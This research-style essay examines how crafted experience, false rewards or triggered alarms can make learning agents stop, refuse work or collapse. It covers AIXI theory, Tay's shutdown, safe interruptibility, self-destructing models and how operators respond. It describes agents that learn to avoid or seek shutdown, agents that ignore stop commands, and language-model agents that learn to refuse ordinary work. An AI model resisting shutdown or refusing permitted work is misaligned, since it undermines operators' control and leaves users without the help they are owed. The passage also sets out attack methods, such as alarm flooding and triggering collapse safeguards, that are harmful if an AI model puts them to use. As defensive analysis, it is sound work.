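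Continual backpropagation could erase learning without triggering an alarm. An attacker might fill the input stream with examples that leave certain useful units inactive. With a decay rate of η = 0.99, a unit's utility falls to 0.7% of its earlier value after 500 inactive steps, and the unit becomes a candidate for replacement. The replacement rate limits the damage. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units loses one unit every ten steps, or 100 over 1,000 steps. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this attack, or deliberately provoked rollbacks in a learner that tests each task.

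Operators can limit the harm from false alarms by saving the data they reject and the version of the system trained on it. If an investigation shows that the data was legitimate, they can restore what the system learned from it, so the false alarm only delays that learning. This is easy when a system learns in separate tasks. With continual backpropagation, the operator would have to save each unit's weights before the algorithm replaces the unit. By the time the operator restores the old unit, the rest of the network might have changed too much for it to work as before.

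## Can crafted experience make an agent stop for good, and what does that mean for off switches?

Crafted experience can make an agent stop working, but the agent seldom stops for good unless the environment or the operator makes the stop permanent. An agent can learn to do nothing or to end its own episodes, and it can enter a state it cannot leave. Its operators may also withdraw it because of what it did, even if it can still learn, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016.

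Most of the theory concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, so theorems about it show what could go wrong in principle but give little evidence of how often it would happen.

### When stopping pays better than continuing

A switched-off agent earns no reward, so an agent does better by staying on only if its total reward would be above zero. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step of an episode that can last 100 steps, and can end the episode at any time. Its best choice is to stay on and collect 100. If an attacker subtracts 2 from every reward, staying on for all 100 steps would earn −100, so the best choice is to end the episode at once. If the agent couldn't end episodes early, the same subtraction wouldn't affect its choices, because it would lower the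 total for every course of action by 200.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a similar result for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. In AIXI's mathematics, the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies:

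probability of death = 1 − sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations

They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Suppose one action leads to certain death and another has a nonzero expected value. If rewards are never negative, the other action's expected value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative expected value, so the agent chooses death.

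This result depends on death being worth exactly 0, but a designer can give it any other value by adding an explicit death state. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also argue, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the shortfall can represent total ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as it represents death. That reading leads to different ways of calculating expected reward.

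To attack a real learner this way, an attacker would have to control most of its rewards for long enough to make continuing look worse than stopping. The agent would also need an action that ends the episode. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 would block the attack, because the attacker could then make continuing worthless but never worse than stopping. Limiting them to between −1 and 1 would not block it, because rewards could still be negative.

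An agent that restarts after every episode can learn from experience that ending an episode early brings more reward. After the attacker leaves, it may keep ending its episodes too early to notice that the rewards are back to normal. An agent that can't restart can't learn this way, because it has no later episodes once it stops.

Martin and colleagues show that this limitation makes even AIXI overconfident. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one where each step carries a 10% risk of death. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and the agent never observes that. After surviving 22 steps, it considers the safe world about ten times as likely, whichever world it is in. Its estimate of the risk on its current path eventually goes to zero, but this does not hold for actions it never takes, so an agent that always keeps away from a cliff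 does not come to believe that jumping is safe. An attacker could in principle exploit the overconfidence by staging many hazards that the agent survives and then one that kills it.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could also serve as a safety device. An agent that seeks its own death would shut itself down once it was capable enough, before it could threaten people. They concede that such an agent would be dangerous in itself, and that a safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design.

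### A false lesson that the agent never checks

An agent can also get stuck because it expects disaster if it tries anything new. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can happen to AIXI if it starts with the wrong prior (its beliefs before any experience).

They take any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing, and construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It splits the agent's belief between two descriptions of the world. One is an ordinary mixture of possible environments. The other is the same until the agent departs from the policy, after which it pays 0 forever. For a small number ε, the agent's belief in each is

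belief in the punishing world = 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

belief in the ordinary mixture = ε ÷ (1 + ε)

With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from the policy earns nothing in the punishing world and an average of at most 1 per step in the ordinary one. The expected value of departing is therefore at most ε ÷ (1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 per step from it, even if another action would actually give a reward of 1 every time.

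Experience does not correct the mistake, because both worlds produce the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so its beliefs about them never change. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can trap an agent in any loop, or on any arm of a bandit problem, that provides some reward. The agent leaves only if it expects very little reward from the policy.

This theorem does not describe an attack through data, because an outsider who only supplies experience does not choose the agent's prior. But false experience can have a similar effect on an agent with a more reasonable prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that an attacker could exploit. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then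 on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action giving 0 forever, and its discount factor is 0.9.

At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth it, with an expected value of 0.5875 compared with 0.5 for the safe one. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. Its belief that the action never pays rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

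102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

The agent therefore takes the safe action forever. This example has no attacker, but one false reward would be enough to cause the same outcome. If the uncertain action had really given a reward of 1 since step 50, and an attacker changed the step 100 reward to 0, the agent would rule out the truth and never try the action again, permanently losing half of its possible reward.

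The agent is this fragile partly because it assumes its rewards contain no errors. If it allowed for errors, it would keep some belief in the true explanation, though it might still decide that another try was not worthwhile. Language model agents that learn to refuse ordinary work can get stuck in a similar way.

### Agents that try everything

More exploration would correct such false lessons, but it is dangerous where some mistakes are permanent. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always reach any state from any other. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to learn well in every environment.

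They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This is a weak standard, because an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could there. They also assume that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum forever.

Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed chance of success. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity to act before it had no way to destroy itself.

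The main step of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying every plan for as long as it gets the chance. Suppose it tried some plan ten times and then never again, although it could have. In an environment that is identical except that the eleventh try brings the maximum reward forever, the agent would make the same observations, behave the same way, and never get that reward. That contradicts the guarantee that it learns to do well in every environment.

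If a plan has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, then

chance of surviving *n* tries ≤ (1 − ε)^*n*

With ε = 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%. A second theorem shows that for agents that only have to do well on average over time, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

An attacker could destroy an agent of this kind without falsifying anything, by keeping a fatal option within its reach and waiting. However, the theorem sets no time limit, and practical agents do not have this guarantee. Many of them explore less as training goes on, which protects them from fatal experiments but leaves them more vulnerable to false lessons. The bandit algorithms that provably recover from poisoning do so because they never give up on an action for good, which would be dangerous in an environment with traps.

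Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

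*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable by the usual standards, the agent can learn to avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to environments without resets, where actions can permanently change what is possible. Both approaches depend on a trustworthy mentor, so an attacker would have reason to impersonate the mentor or corrupt its advice.

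### How Tay went offline

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American, and Fortune (2016) reported that it was supposed to learn more about language the more people it talked to. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) says Microsoft shut Tay down in less than 24 hours because its tweets included racist, sexist and antisemitic language. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the chatbot.

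If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever text followed. Many of its worst messages came about this way, although people often describe Tay as a learner that its users corrupted. A news report in the AI Incident Database examined Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written.

The personal blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the timeline. Users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours trying to provoke it, apparently without poisoning it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the repeat function by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

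It is less clear whether the repeated text also affected what Tay learned. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the text and reused it, but withdrew the claim after searching for later examples and finding none. PromptRiskDB reproduces a contrary account from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that account, attackers used the function to skew Tay's data, and Tay then repeated abusive language to innocent users without prompting.

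Tay made some offensive remarks without a repeat command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. A reporter for MIT Technology Review also received an offensive reply without doing much to provoke it. But such replies could just as easily have come from the text Microsoft used to build Tay as from that day's conversations. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that the public does not know whether the repeat function was built in or learned. The public evidence therefore suggests that copying was a major cause, but it does not show how much learning contributed.

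Attackers could get Tay withdrawn without damaging its ability to learn. They could have drawn embarrassing output just as easily from a frozen chatbot with the same function. The shutdown lasted because Microsoft maintained it. A week after the launch, the company accidentally reactivated Tay during testing. Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) reports that Tay began replying to its own tweets in an endless loop and was offline again within minutes.

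Another chatbot partly recovered because its developer left it running. Exploring Possibility Space quotes the developer, whose bot started making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The logs suggested that one hostile user was responsible. After a few more months of conversations, the bot made such remarks much less often, though still occasionally. This is an anecdote without measurements, but it suggests that an operator who withdraws an agent immediately may never find out whether the damage would have faded.

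Miller and colleagues argue that learning software is always vulnerable to this kind of abuse, so developers should expect it. They think Microsoft staff should have monitored Tay closely enough in its first 24 hours to keep offensive messages from reaching the public. Attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding. They also point to a social media service whose software learned from users' posts to screen them and published nothing of its own.

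### Which learners can an interruption teach?

An off switch may stop working if the agent learns to avoid it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, points out that if shutdown earns 0, an agent can earn more by preventing it when it expects positive reward from continuing, or by seeking it when it expects negative reward. This explanation matches Martin and colleagues' result.

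*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can distort learning even if nobody intends it. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in to protect it. The robot then gets the reward on only about half of its trips outside, for an average of about 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors and sort boxes.

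Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns what would be best without interruptions. They propose that an interruption should temporarily override the agent's actions, so that stopping looks like something the agent did itself. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Q-learning, the method of the base station in the jamming experiment, and Sarsa, a close relative, move each estimate towards different targets:

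Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.5, the best next action is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. If the operator forces the agent to stop, Q-learning's target is still 2, but Sarsa's drops from 2 to 1. The interruptions therefore lower the value Sarsa learns for this situation, and the agent may start to avoid it.

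Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made so by calculating its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. They leave open whether every algorithm has a similar fix, and mention policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as an unclear case. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. PPO, the algorithm in the experiment with harmful messages, is a policy-gradient method. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once.

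The guarantee for Q-learning has limits that matter for attacks. It assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover traps the agent can't leave. It also applies only if the interruption overrides the agent's actions. If someone cuts the robot's power outdoors and the robot records a reward of 0, Q-learning will include that 0 in its estimate of the value of going outside.

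Interruptions can also prevent a learner from exploring. If an operator stopped an agent every time it approached a new area, it would never learn what was there. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let the agent ignore some stop commands at random, less and less often as time passes. One schedule that satisfies their theorem makes it obey with probability

1 − 1 ÷ log *t*

at step *t*. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop commands. It decides afresh at every step, so the chance that it ignores a command that lasts three steps is only about 0.04%. Even so, few operators would want an emergency stop that works this way.

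An attacker who could trigger interruptions could therefore teach a Sarsa-like robot to avoid a useful job by stopping it whenever it started the job. Like other false lessons, this one might outlast the attack. A Q-learning robot would not learn this lesson from overrides, but the attacker could still deprive it of experience. Orseau and Armstrong intend agents to respond only to stop signals their designers specified, such as digitally signed messages, which outsiders could not forge if the key stayed secret.

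They also prove that an ideal agent for all deterministic computable environments can be safely interruptible, which counters the worry that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the agent in the proof never stops exploring at random, so it could eventually fall into any trap that stays within its reach.

### Stops that outsiders can trigger

People can't watch an agent all the time, so operators may want it to stop automatically when something looks wrong. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that stops when a system recognises that it is about to go over a cliff. Such a stop depends on data, so anyone who can produce the right image can stop the robot. Digitally signing the data doesn't prevent this, because a signature does not establish that the camera is looking at a real cliff.

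In an invented example, an online agent switches itself off if more than 20 of its latest 1,000 sessions raise an alarm. If honest users never raise one, an attacker needs 21 suspicious sessions to stop it. If investigating each stop takes four hours, the attacker can keep the agent offline for nearly the whole day with six rounds, or 126 sessions. If honest users account for 15 alarms in the latest 1,000 sessions, the attacker needs only six more to stop the agent.

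The operator could raise the limit to 100 alarms, but a real attack could then do more damage before the agent stopped. After repeated false stops, the operator might also disable the automatic stop. It may be better to count alarms for each account and suspend only the accounts that cause them. An attacker would then need many accounts to stop the whole service, although a compromised tool or website that many users rely on could still raise alarms on all their accounts.

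### Models built to collapse

Some researchers have built models to lose their abilities under certain training. They want to make openly released models hard to misuse, because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune away ordinary safeguards. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that a misuser would do better to train a new one from scratch. Such a model would in effect have lost plasticity for that task alone.

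The method repeatedly simulates someone adapting the model to the unwanted task, then adjusts the starting weights to make that adaptation less successful. In a small experiment on a model similar to BERT, an early language model, the method largely prevented the model from learning to identify people's gender while preserving its ability to classify professions. Training against the unwanted task without simulating the adaptation did not make misuse much harder.

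*CTRAP* (2025) goes further and makes the whole model collapse when it is fine-tuned on harmful data. During preparation, the method calculates where the weights would end up after a harmful fine-tuning step, and trains the model to lose its general abilities at those weights. Fine-tuning the prepared model on purely harmful data sharply raised the measure of collapse as the model learned the harmful behaviour. Mixing in harmless data slowed both the collapse and the learning of harmful behaviour. With purely harmless data, the model did not collapse.

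*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces a similar method called SEAM and reports how well a protected model learns harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary one. The table shows both models' scores after fine-tuning on each harmless task.

| Harmless task | Ordinary model | Model with SEAM |
|---|---|---|
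| Judging whether a review is positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School maths problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

Harmless training did not trigger the collapse in either set of experiments. The slower collapse on mixed data is the bigger concern for an agent that learns from its users. If an operator kept training a protected model on conversations after deployment, an attacker could submit harmful examples to trigger the safeguard and disable the model, even though neither the operator nor the other users wanted to misuse it. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this, or what share of harmful data such an attack would need.

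The collapse might not be permanent, since the operator could restore a saved copy. These methods require control of the model's training, so they do not show that an outsider could build such a trap through data. But they make it plausible that a network can work normally, learn harmless tasks well and still contain a weakness that particular data will trigger.

### Freezing, rolling back or stopping

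An operator who suspects an attack can freeze learning, roll the agent back or stop it completely. Freezing prevents further damage through learning only if it covers the agent's written memory as well as its weights, and it leaves existing damage in place. Rolling back can remove the damage, but it also removes any legitimate learning since the checkpoint. Stopping the agent completely prevents it from doing further harm but also ends its useful work.

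In an invented example, a healthy agent produces 100 units of work a day, and each day of learning raises its daily output by one unit. The operator suspects an attack that would have lowered the agent's output by 30 units, and investigating takes five days. In that time, a healthy agent that kept learning would produce 510 units. The table shows how much less than this the operator gets with each response, assuming that a checkpoint from ten days ago is clean.

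| Response | What the operator gives up | Loss if the attack is real | Loss if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning | New learning during the investigation | 160 units | 10 units |
| Roll back ten days, then freeze | New learning and the last ten days of old learning | 60 units | 60 units |
| Full stop | All work during the investigation | 510 units | 510 units |

Freezing is the best choice here if the chance of a real attack is below one in three, and rollback is better above that. Rollback without freezing would avoid some of the loss, but the attacker could attack again during the investigation.

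On these numbers, a full stop makes sense only if running the restored version for five days would risk more than 450 units of additional harm. The risk could easily be that high for an agent that transfers money, deletes files or controls machinery, because restoring it would not undo what it had done. For an agent that only drafts text for people to check, a full stop would usually do more harm than it prevented.

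The choice also determines how much an attacker gains from false alarms. With one false alarm a month, this operator would lose 10 units each time if the automatic response froze learning, and 510 if it stopped the agent. This favours freezing learning automatically when training data looks suspicious, and stopping the agent only when a person decides to or there are signs of immediate danger. The freeze also needs an end date or a clear test for resuming. Otherwise, an attacker could use a false alarm to stop the agent from learning indefinitely, without damaging the network.
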